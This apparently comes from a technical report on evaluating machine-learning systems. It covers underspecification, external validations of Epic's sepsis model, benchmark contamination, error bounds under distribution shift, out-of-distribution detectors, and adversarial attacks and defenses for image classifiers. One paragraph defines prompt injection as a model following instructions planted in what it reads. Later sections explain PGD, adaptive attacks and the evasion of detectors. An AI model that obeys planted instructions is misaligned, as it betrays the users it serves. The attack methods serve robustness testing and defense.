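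D'Amour and colleagues call the problem behind the tumor result underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. The skin cancer model's reliance on ink was a different fault. Ink predicted the labels in its data, so any model that made the best use of those data would have relied on it. When training is underspecified, the data don't determine which features a model will rely on. Only some of the possible models rely on features that will still work after the shift, and scores on the test set don't show which ones.

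D'Amour and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The 50 copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Their accuracy on heavily pixelated photographs averaged 19.7% and varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs gave little indication of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

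D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with medical models intended for real use. The performance of ten copies of a diabetic retinopathy model varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test. The performance of ten copies of a skin condition model varied more for some skin types than overall, though the researchers call that result exploratory, and chance could explain most of it.

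If two models have the same test-set score and only one of them meets the claim, the score can't show whether the claim is true. Shift tests can, but only for the trained model that was tested. A developer who retrains with the same code and data has a new model and has to repeat the tests. If the developer trains 50 copies and picks the one with the best shift-test result, that copy needs a fresh test before the developer reports a result, since some of its lead is probably luck.

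### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes record software used by many US hospitals, released a model that scores patients' risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, the model's fact sheet listed an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

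In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on their own hospital's patients. They looked back at 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, excluding scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations, and the model's AUC was 0.63. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that, at the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

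Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic had used hospital billing codes as labels and the moment a clinician intervened as the onset, according to MedCity News (2021). The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of them said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The two figures therefore measured different properties, and a hospital that read only the fact sheet could easily have mistaken one for the other.

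Epic replied that the study had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and had chosen a low threshold that flags many patients. It also told TechTarget that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The threshold affects the number of false alarms but not the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. The objection about tuning is stronger, because the fact sheet could be accurate for a tuned model. In that case, the claim should list tuning as one of the operating conditions.

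Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients that linked its system to a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation. This is evidence about patient outcomes, which arguably matter more than the model's predictive accuracy. A hospital may save lives with a mediocre predictor if its staff respond well to the alerts, but the link doesn't show that the model caused the reduction.

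Later tests of the same model gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* puts the AUCs from external validations between 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.83. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that the number of sepsis alerts jumped when Covid arrived. In another Michigan study, the model did no better than chance when using only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. That suggests the model had partly been detecting doctors' own suspicions. One of its inputs is an order for antibiotics, which is a good sign that a doctor already suspects infection.

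In November 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals train on their own patients' data using a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. These results were similar to or higher than Epic's internal figure for the new version, which was 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

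But one number still doesn't describe the model's performance everywhere. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The new AUCs also leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the researchers followed Epic's advice to exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the old one.

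### Language models and data that may not be new

What counts as a new condition for a language model isn't obvious. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes one way to decide. The study used AI agents to look for fixes to known faults in language models, and tested each fix on a second set of tasks that probed the same fault in a new scenario, subject area or format. For prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that someone has planted in the material it reads, the second set changed the format by having the model act as an agent with tools. A fix that passes the second test has done more than fit the original tasks, but the result applies only to that fault.

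A model with good average accuracy can still be weak in some areas. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) examines models that detect fake news in social media posts. One model had an average accuracy of 88.65%, with 97.37% on military news and 75.00% on science news. A user who mostly checks science stories would get much lower accuracy than the average.

Training a model for one kind of task can also reduce its accuracy on other data. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) looks at models tuned by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good answers. It compares a specialist model with its baseline on data increasingly distant in meaning from the specialist's training data. The specialist was clearly better on familiar data, but its lead shrank as the distance grew, and its accuracy eventually fell below the baseline's. A developer who tested only on the familiar benchmark would have reported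 the improvement and missed the decline.

A more basic problem is that a language model may already have seen the test. Developers train these models on text from much of the public web, and published benchmarks, sometimes with their answers, are on the web too. This is called contamination. Suppose a share c of the questions was in the training data, and the model gets a score s on the whole test. Even if it answered every leaked question correctly, its accuracy t on the rest must satisfy

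t ≥ (s − c) / (1 − c)

If the model scored 72% and 30% of the questions had leaked, it got at least 60% of the unseen ones right. The formula is useful only if someone knows c, the fraction of questions that leaked. The developer can search the training data for copies of the questions but may miss paraphrases and translations, and outsiders usually can't search the data.

Developers can avoid some of this by keeping test questions private or by writing them after the training data are complete. Neither guarantees that the questions are substantially new, since a question written today can differ from an old one only in its numbers. Fresh data are easier to get for systems that work with local records, such as the sepsis model, because next month's patient records are not yet on the web.

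Some would say that it hardly matters whether the test is new if the training data already contain fog, night scenes and every common dialect, because these are then no longer shifts. There is evidence for this view. On a test set of sculptures, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet objects, Taori and colleagues found that extra training data brought up to 29.1 points of effective robustness. In tests by D'Amour and colleagues, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images classified 55.5% of the heavily pixelated photographs correctly, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. Today's models train on far more data than the models in either study.

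Broad training plausibly removes many shifts, but it is hard to know which ones. The gains in Taori and colleagues' tests were uneven. Accuracy still varied among copies of the larger network, about five times as much on photographs of objects in unusual settings as on comparable ordinary photographs. Broad training data are a good reason to expect robustness, but a developer who claims it still has to test for it in the conditions the claim covers.

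### From tested conditions to untested ones

Passing a shift test is direct evidence about the conditions tested. If those conditions are a random sample from a larger group, a developer can use statistics to extend the result to the whole group, but each condition counts as only one test, as each repeated scenario did in the previous section. Suppose a developer picks 20 of its customers' hospitals at random, tests the model on data from thousands of patients at each, and finds that accuracy meets the required level at all 20. Using the same calculation as for single tests, it can claim with 95% confidence that accuracy falls short at no more than about 14% of its customers' hospitals. With four hospitals, the limit would be about 53%. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study were not even a random sample, because they were the researchers' own institutions. Wong and colleagues therefore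 recommend that each hospital validate the model locally.

The developer has to argue that conditions outside the sampled group resemble the tested ones in whatever way affects the system. A tumor detector that works with five staining methods will probably work with a sixth that produces colors in the same range. The argument is weaker for a new scanner, which may also change sharpness and contrast. The same five tests provide almost no evidence about accuracy at a hospital that labels tumors by a different rule. If the developer can also quantify how far the new conditions may differ from the tested ones, they may be able to calculate how far accuracy can fall.

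## Bounds on accuracy when the shift is limited or detected

A mathematical bound on the error rate can cover every hospital whose data differ from the tested data by at most a stated amount. The developer measures the error rate under the tested distribution P, chooses a distance measure between distributions, and calculates the highest error rate possible under any distribution Q within the stated distance of P.

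### Three bounds

Let L be 1 when the system is wrong and 0 when it is right, so that the average of L is the error rate. Write p and q for the probabilities that P and Q give to each pair of an input and its label. The error rates then differ by

err_Q − err_P = Σ L · (q − p)

This sum is largest if the system is wrong exactly where q exceeds p. The total of q − p over those pairs is the total variation distance, TV, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Therefore

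err_Q ≤ err_P + TV(P, Q)

A system with 2% error under P has at most 12% error under any Q at a distance of 0.1 from P. In the worst case, the shift moves a tenth of the total probability from inputs the system gets right to inputs it gets wrong. Real shifts can come close to this. In the earlier Covid example, the share of SARS patients rose from 3% to 20%, a distance of at most 0.17. The error rose from 4.9% to 21.6%, just under the bound of 21.9%.

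The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average under P of (q/p − 1)². For example, it is 0.25 if half of the inputs become 1.5 times as likely and the rest become half as likely. Since q/p − 1 averages zero under P, the difference in error rates can also be written as

err_Q − err_P = E_P[ (q/p − 1) · (L − err_P) ]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the square root of the product of the average squares, which gives

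err_Q ≤ err_P + √( χ² · Var_P(L) )

With 2% error, the variance of L is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. If χ² is at most 0.25, the error can rise by at most √(0.25 × 0.0196) = 0.07, or 7 percentage points, to 9%.

The simplest bound concerns subgroups. If a subgroup makes up a share α of P, its errors alone contribute α times its error rate to the total, so

err_subgroup ≤ err_P / α

If a model's overall error rate is 2%, its error rate on any subgroup that makes up a tenth of the data is at most 20%. This holds even for subgroups that nobody has thought of. The total variation bound is almost useless here, because switching entirely to such a subgroup is a shift of 0.9, so the bound only guarantees an error rate of at most 92%.

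The developer knows err_P only from a sample, so each bound should start from the upper confidence limit on that rate. The distances have to cover labels as well as inputs, or the bound needs a separate term for changes in how inputs relate to labels. Tian's *Lecture 2* (2024) uses the average difference between the old and new labeling rules as this term.

### When every input moves a little

If a new scanner makes every image slightly brighter than any image in the old data, the two distributions do not overlap, so their total variation distance is 1 even if the change is harmless. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. A limit on this average still allows large individual changes, since a shift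 could leave nine in ten inputs unchanged and move the rest by ten times the limit.

Distributionally robust optimization trains a model for the worst distribution within such a limit. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, apply it to neural networks. Searching all distributions within a limit ρ is intractable for these networks, so they charge a price γ for each unit of change. For each training example z₀, they look for the altered version z with the highest loss ℓ after paying for the change:

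φ(z₀) = max over z of [ ℓ(z) − γ · c(z, z₀) ]

Here c is the cost of the change, typically the squared distance. They then train the model on the altered examples. The average of φ also yields a certificate. A shift within the limit makes changes that cost at most ρ on average, so it pays at most γρ, and

worst-case loss ≤ γρ + average φ + sampling error

The certificate is valid only if the search finds the true maximum. When the loss is smooth and γ is high, the search can find it because there is only one peak. But a high γ corresponds to a small ρ, so Sinha and colleagues promise only small to moderate robustness. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training examples, and the model was at least 99% accurate on ordinary test images. The sampling error is a bigger problem. Sinha and colleagues concede that it may make the bounds too large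 for security-critical uses, and they omit it when they plot their certificates.

Kumar and colleagues get usable numbers by adding randomness to the input. Before classifying an image, their system changes it at random, for instance by shifting its colors. If two images differ by much less than the typical random change, their randomized versions mostly overlap. Let ψ(d) be an upper limit on the total variation distance between the randomized versions of two images a distance d apart. By the first bound above, the system's chances of being right on the two images differ by at most ψ(d). Now pair each original image with its shifted version. If the average distance within pairs is at most ε, and ψ is a concave function, meaning that it rises ever more slowly, then

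accuracy under Q ≥ accuracy under P − ψ(ε)

For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, ψ(ε) is 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. A shift a tenth as large as σ lowers accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and a shift as large as σ lowers it by at most 38. More noise reduces this loss, but it also makes the images harder to classify even without a shift.

Kumar and colleagues tested a ResNet-110 network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For hue, their system rotates the colors by a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees. The randomized image then has the same distribution whatever the original hue shift, so ψ is zero, and they certified 87.9% accuracy under hue shifts of any size. For changes in the strength of red, green and blue, the system keeps one randomly chosen color channel and rescales it, which gave a certified accuracy of 87.1%. Calculating a certificate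 from 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds.

These two results are so strong because the system discards the information that the shift would change. That works for telling cats from trucks, but not for telling ripe fruit from unripe. Ordinary noise was used for brightness and saturation, and certified accuracy fell as the permitted shift grew.

The same guarantee covers an attacker who changes images by at most ε on average and makes the largest changes to the most vulnerable ones. It applies to overall accuracy, so any single prediction may still change. Kumar and colleagues also note that the method needs a distance defined in advance, so it may not suit weather patterns or facial expressions. Their proof assumes the labels stay the same.

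### How large is the real shift?

The main objection to all these bounds is that the developer has to know how far the new data will be from the old. A hospital can't rely on a certificate for hue shifts if it can't tell whether its new scanner changes only the hue.

Unlabeled data from the new conditions help, but only partly. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one distribution will do well on another. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes the usual form of the answer:

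new error ≤ old error + distance between the inputs + λ

The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single classifier of the kind considered can achieve on the old and new data together. A developer can use labeled old data to estimate the old error and unlabeled inputs to estimate the distance. Estimating λ usually takes some labels from the new conditions.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that assumptions about these terms are unavoidable. Even under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not, learning can fail unless the old and new inputs are similar and some classifier does well on both. If either condition is missing, every learning algorithm has cases where it has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on at least half of the new inputs, however much labeled old data and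 unlabeled new data it gets.

The survey gives an example much like this one. Old inputs lie at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, all with label 0. New inputs lie at 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on, all with label 1. No input has two labels, so this counts as covariate shift. A classifier that only compares inputs with a cutoff puts almost the same share of old and new inputs on each side, yet the best such classifier for the old data is wrong about nearly all the new data.

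Few real problems are this contrived. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that people often read too much into the impossibility result, because its proof does not address problems that would be easy to learn without the shift. A developer who relies on this argument is assuming that the real problem is one of the easier ones, and should give reasons. For example, an engineer who knows how a scanner works can argue that it changes brightness but not what counts as a tumor, which unlabeled images alone can't establish.

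### Estimates from old labels and new inputs

If covariate shift holds, a developer can reweight the old test results by importance sampling, giving each labeled input x the weight q(x)/p(x), where p and q are the old and new input distributions. For example, if patients over 80 make up 1% of the old data and 50% of the new, each patient over 80 in the old data gets a weight of 50. With 10,000 labeled patients, half of the estimate depends on 100 of them. If the old data contain no patients over 80, reweighting can't estimate accuracy for that group.

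Reweighting can also backfire when a developer uses it to retrain a model. Suppose the old inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The classifier outputs 1 below a cutoff and 0 above it. The best cutoff for the old data is 0.7, which is wrong only above 0.9. If all the new inputs lie above 0.9 and are still labeled 1, this classifier is always wrong on them, and reweighting fixes it by moving the cutoff to 1. But if the new inputs are labeled 0 instead, the original classifier is always right on them, and reweighting makes it always wrong. The developer has the same labeled old data and unlabeled new data in both cases, so can't tell from them whether reweighting will help.

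With conformal prediction, the system gives a set of answers that contains the right one with, say, 90% probability, instead of a single answer. The developer takes labeled examples that were not used in training, scores how badly the right answer fits the model's prediction on each, and finds the cutoff that 90% of the scores stay below, with a small correction for sample size. For a new input, the set includes every answer that scores below the cutoff. The guarantee requires the new input to come from the same distribution as the labeled examples. Under covariate shift, the developer can weight the examples before finding the cutoff, so that each patient over 80 in the labeled examples counts 50 times.

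The 90% is an average over all new inputs, and it need not hold for the ones a system answers on its own. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, study an operator who wants the system to answer at least a certain share of queries, with at most a certain share of the answers wrong. Across 1,024 simulated settings, their method certified both limits in 583 when it had the exact weights, but in only 8 when it had to estimate them, with no violations in either case. Weighted conformal prediction, which was not designed for this joint guarantee, clearly violated it in 40 settings. Liu and colleagues also prove that if the developer knows only an upper bound on the weights, no method can match the known-weight results in all cases, however large the samples.

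Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence on unlabeled inputs. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the old inputs, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 90% of those inputs. If its confidence is above 0.7 on only 75% of the new inputs, its estimated accuracy there is 75%. This works if confidence and accuracy fall together. The skin cancer model that relied on surgical ink could stay confident about unmarked lesions while getting many of them wrong. Estimates based on agreement between models have a similar weakness. Two clinics with identical images but different labels would get the same estimate from any label-free method, and it would be wrong for at least one of them.

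### Algorithms that may refuse to certify

In testable learning with distribution shift, an algorithm receives labeled old data and unlabeled new data, and either rejects the new data or accepts it and returns a classifier. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, require that, with high probability, any classifier it returns has low error on the new data, and that, also with high probability, it accepts when the old and new inputs have the same distribution. The second condition rules out an algorithm that always rejects, but it allows one that rejects at the slightest shift.

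One algorithm compares averages of the inputs' features, and of products of up to k features, in the old and new data. If these differ too much, the algorithm returns no model. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the old data. The check works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the averages match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the old data must nearly agree on the new data.

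This requires no assumption about the new inputs, but the impossibility results still apply. When no classifier fits both datasets perfectly, the error bound includes a multiple of λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. An accepted classifier may therefore be inaccurate if the labels have changed.

The guarantees also cover only simple models so far. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first provably efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. The fastest ones handle networks with a single hidden layer, or a single unit of a common type, and require the training inputs to be well behaved. The algorithms train their own model by a form of polynomial regression, so a developer can't use them to certify an existing image classifier.

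Two results suggest that faster algorithms will not remove all of these limits. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, without assumptions about the training data, deciding whether to refuse a whole dataset is essentially as hard as deciding which individual inputs to refuse. Efficient algorithms therefore need assumptions about the training data, even for classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a new standard for the error of accepted classifiers. Meeting it is at least as hard as ordinary learning when no classifier fits the data perfectly.

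A refusal to certify can itself be useful. When Liu and colleagues tried to certify a question-answering system that moved from SQuAD, a collection of questions, to NewsQA, a collection based on news articles, their method returned a refusal. The refusal was probably right, because a later analysis estimated that the system could not have answered the required share of questions within the error limit.

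### Accurate, or else it raises an alarm

A developer who can't limit the shift in advance may still claim that the system is accurate or else raises an alarm. This claim needs two numbers:

Pr[ wrong and no alarm ] ≤ a, in every condition the claim covers
Pr[ alarm ] ≤ b, in ordinary conditions

Without the second, a system that always raises the alarm would satisfy the claim.

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest method treats low confidence in the classifier's top answer as a sign of unfamiliarity, but networks can assign very high confidence to inputs unlike anything in their training data. Other detectors measure how far the network's internal representation of an input is from those of the training examples.

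Researchers usually score detectors by their AUC for telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. They also report the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. Even a 5% false alarm rate can be too high. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, a detector at that threshold will raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones per 100,000 inputs. The people who receive these alarms will soon stop checking them.

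Both scores depend on which unfamiliar inputs the tester chose. Telling photographs of clothing from handwritten digits is much easier than telling apart images from two similar scanners. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, found that even SOTIF, a road-vehicle standard that addresses unknown scenarios, had no strict criteria for robustness to out-of-distribution inputs, so developers had to choose their own pass mark.

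A high detection rate doesn't by itself make the remaining answers more accurate. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 40% of shifted inputs, and its detector flags 90% of shifted inputs, at the same rate whether the classifier is right or wrong. Only 4% of shifted inputs lead to an unflagged error, but the classifier is still wrong on 40% of the shifted inputs that aren't flagged. That error rate falls only if the detector flags inputs the classifier gets wrong more often than inputs it gets right.

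Detectors that check one input at a time also miss shifts in which every input is familiar. A dark traffic signal is a familiar input, and only the number of dark signals on December 20 was unusual. A monitor that counts inputs over time can detect this, though the system may make mistakes before the count is high enough. If the labels change but the inputs do not, as when a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis, a detector that uses only inputs cannot detect the shift, so the developer has to keep checking some of the answers.

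*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) combines a drift alarm with a certified rule for when a language model should decline to answer. The system estimates the risk of error from signs such as uncertainty and inconsistent answers, and the model answers only when that risk is below a threshold. The researchers choose candidate thresholds on half of the labeled data and certify them on the other half. The system separately checks which known population an input comes from, and it switches to a stricter threshold if the input fits none of them or the alarm has gone off. The guarantee holds only if new data from a population resemble the labeled data from it. For unknown populations, the stricter threshold is a sensible precaution without a guarantee.

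Certifying such a rule separately for many groups takes a lot of labels. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many examples are needed to certify that a system is right on at least 90% of the inputs it answers. If the system is in fact right on 95%, one group needs 179 answered examples for an 80% chance of getting a certificate. With fifty groups, each needs 450. If the system is right on only 91%, each of the fifty needs 13,407. A developer may therefore be unable to prove that a system meets its target unless the system clearly exceeds it. These figures also assume no shift between certification and use.

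An attacker can also target the detector by searching for an input that the classifier gets wrong and the detector does not flag as unfamiliar. A detector's performance on naturally occurring unfamiliar inputs is therefore only weak evidence of its performance under attack.

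## Testing image classifiers with attacks

Developers test how well a classifier resists attacks by attacking it themselves. They take photographs with known labels and search for changes within a perturbation budget that make the classifier get them wrong.

### Projected gradient descent

The search needs a number to push up. Testers use the loss, L, which is low when the classifier gives the right label a high probability and high when it gives that label a low one. For a photograph x with label y, they want the change δ that solves

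max over δ of L( f(x + δ), y ), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Nobody can try every δ, because a photograph has thousands of pixel values. Projected gradient descent (PGD) climbs toward a high loss in small steps instead. It starts from a random δ within the budget and calculates the gradient, ∇L, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write each step as

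new δ = proj( old δ + α · sign(∇L) )

The sign keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, α. If a step takes a value outside the budget, the projection, proj, moves it back to the edge. Suppose ε is 8/255, α is 2/255, and a pixel value starts 3 levels above its original on the 255-level scale. If its gradient stays positive, the value moves to 5 levels above, then 7, then 9, and the projection moves it back to 8.

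One step raises the loss by roughly α times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Each pixel value adds little to that sum, but a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 of them, which is why changes that people barely notice can cause so many errors. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public ranking of defended classifiers, lists an ordinary network that labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, but none after an attack with a budget of 8/255.

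### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

An attack can miss a harmful change, so robust accuracy can only overestimate R, the share of test photographs that the classifier gets right under every permitted change. Let R_A be the share it still gets right after attack A, and R_AB the share that survives both A and a second attack, B. Then

R ≤ R_AB ≤ R_A

More attacks can therefore lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it.

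Croce and colleagues give an example with 50 photographs, of which the classifier labels 46 correctly. Simple PGD leaves 29 correct, or 58% of the 50. A stronger version makes the classifier mislabel 19 of the 46, leaving 27, and another attack adds one more error, leaving 26, or 52%. The full test of the same classifier gave 59.53%. The two results are consistent because the 52% is an upper bound only for the 50 photographs tested. With a sample that small, chance can easily move the result by 14 points in either direction.

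The choice of attack can affect measured robustness as much as the choice of defense. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% robust accuracy for one training method under 50 steps of PGD, but 42.43% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

### Adversarial training and what it costs

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. With θ for the network's parameters, the developer solves

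min over θ of E[ max over δ of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

In adversarial training, the inner maximization is the attack, usually PGD, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the altered photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

Developers can save computation by training against attacks that take a single large step, but the network may withstand few other attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a network trained this way with a budget of 12/255 correctly classified 80.23% of ordinary photographs but 0% under AutoAttack.

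Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 defended models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The defended models' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the usual ℓ∞ budget, 8.5 on ImageNet, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons used a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

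*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) allows a closer comparison. Its largest network labeled 82.65% of ImageNet photographs correctly after ordinary training. RobustBench lists the adversarially trained version at 73.76% on unaltered photographs, which means about 50% more errors, and at 47.60% under attack. If the ordinary version gets nothing right under attack, as is typical, the adversarially trained version is more accurate overall only when attackers alter more than about 16% of the inputs. A developer may still prefer it when attacks are less frequent, because an error that an attacker chooses can do far more harm than a random one.

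### Defenses that hid their gradients

PGD needs a gradient that points toward errors. In gradient masking, a defense makes the gradient useless without removing the errors. For example, a network can become so confident that its loss rounds to zero, which makes the gradient zero too and leaves the attack with no direction to follow. The image changes that cause errors still exist, and an attacker who gets around the masking will find them.

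Many early defenses got good results because of this effect. According to *MUTEN* (2021), seven of the nine defense papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, relied on it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly. One method was to replace a step that had no useful gradient with a smooth approximation.

Researchers then began to test defenses with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defense, but many did this badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around thirteen published defenses, most of which their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. They picked the thirteen as instructive examples, so we can't estimate from them what share of all defenses would fail. The result does show that a developer's failure to break its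 own defense is weak evidence of robustness.

One easy way to spot a broken test is to give the attacker a budget of 255/255. The attacker can then turn any photograph into any other, so robust accuracy should be zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) applied this check to networks that read marks on voting ballots. One attack with an unlimited budget still left 16% of the answers correct, so the attack was failing, and its results at smaller budgets were unreliable too.

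### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack was meant to make overestimates of robustness rarer. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and a random search that uses no gradients. A classifier counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. *RobustBench* reports that, in a large comparison, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than almost all of the original evaluations.

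Testers combine attacks because a defense that looks excellent under one attack can fail under another. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), one face classifier kept 88.8% accuracy under the random search, 16.9% under the smallest-change attack, 0.9% under each version of PGD, and 0% under all four attacks together.

RobustBench ranks models with AutoAttack and restricts which defenses can enter. In general, a model must have nonzero gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and not run an optimization procedure while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defenses that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks and aims to list the lowest known robust accuracy for each model. Bunzel reports that one model has 75.28% robust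 accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but RobustBench lists it at 73.10%, in second place.

A defense called "ensemble everything everywhere" shows what can happen outside those rules. It makes noisy copies of a photograph at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. It had done well under AutoAttack, and the changes that attacks produced looked like the target class, which many researchers take as a sign of real robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested it on CIFAR-10 with a series of increasingly adaptive attacks:

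| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, aimed at a copy with a simpler way of combining predictions, then used on the original | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the defense's random choices | 27.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

These figures come from only 100 photographs, but a drop of 50 points is far too large to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues used only existing techniques. They also checked the original evaluation by retraining the classifier's last layer to ensure that every photograph had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time.

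An attack that exceeds the budget can push the measured accuracy below the true robust accuracy, so the measurement is no longer a valid upper bound. In an earlier version of the study, one of the defense's developers found a bug in the attack that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered photographs and check them with a separate program that is independent of the attack.

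*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a differently designed attack that gave almost the same figures as AutoAttack on top RobustBench models. This makes it less likely that AutoAttack's results for those models reflect a simple oversight, but both attacks use gradients and could share a weakness.

### The best results so far

CIFAR-10 is tiny by current standards, but no classifier has come close to full robustness on it. These entries from RobustBench all use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

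| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabeled photographs, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Larger network and extra data, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 50 million generated images, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million generated images and a still larger network, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Bartoldson and colleagues set the latest record, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists their model first. Bunzel found in July 2026 that no model in RobustBench was newer than 2024, so the ranking may lag behind the best unpublished or unsubmitted work.

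Most of the gain came from more data and larger networks. A better architecture raised the 2023 record only from 70.69% to 71.07%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of generated data, fitted curves to the results, and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% no matter how much computing power developers used. Reaching that level by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

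In a small test, people also matched the original labels on only about 90% of the attacked photographs. The attack had changed the others so much that the original label no longer fit. For example, a horse might no longer look like one. The usual score still counts a classifier's sensible new answer to such an image as wrong, so it can understate the robustness people care about. But this explains only about 10 points of the 26-point shortfall.

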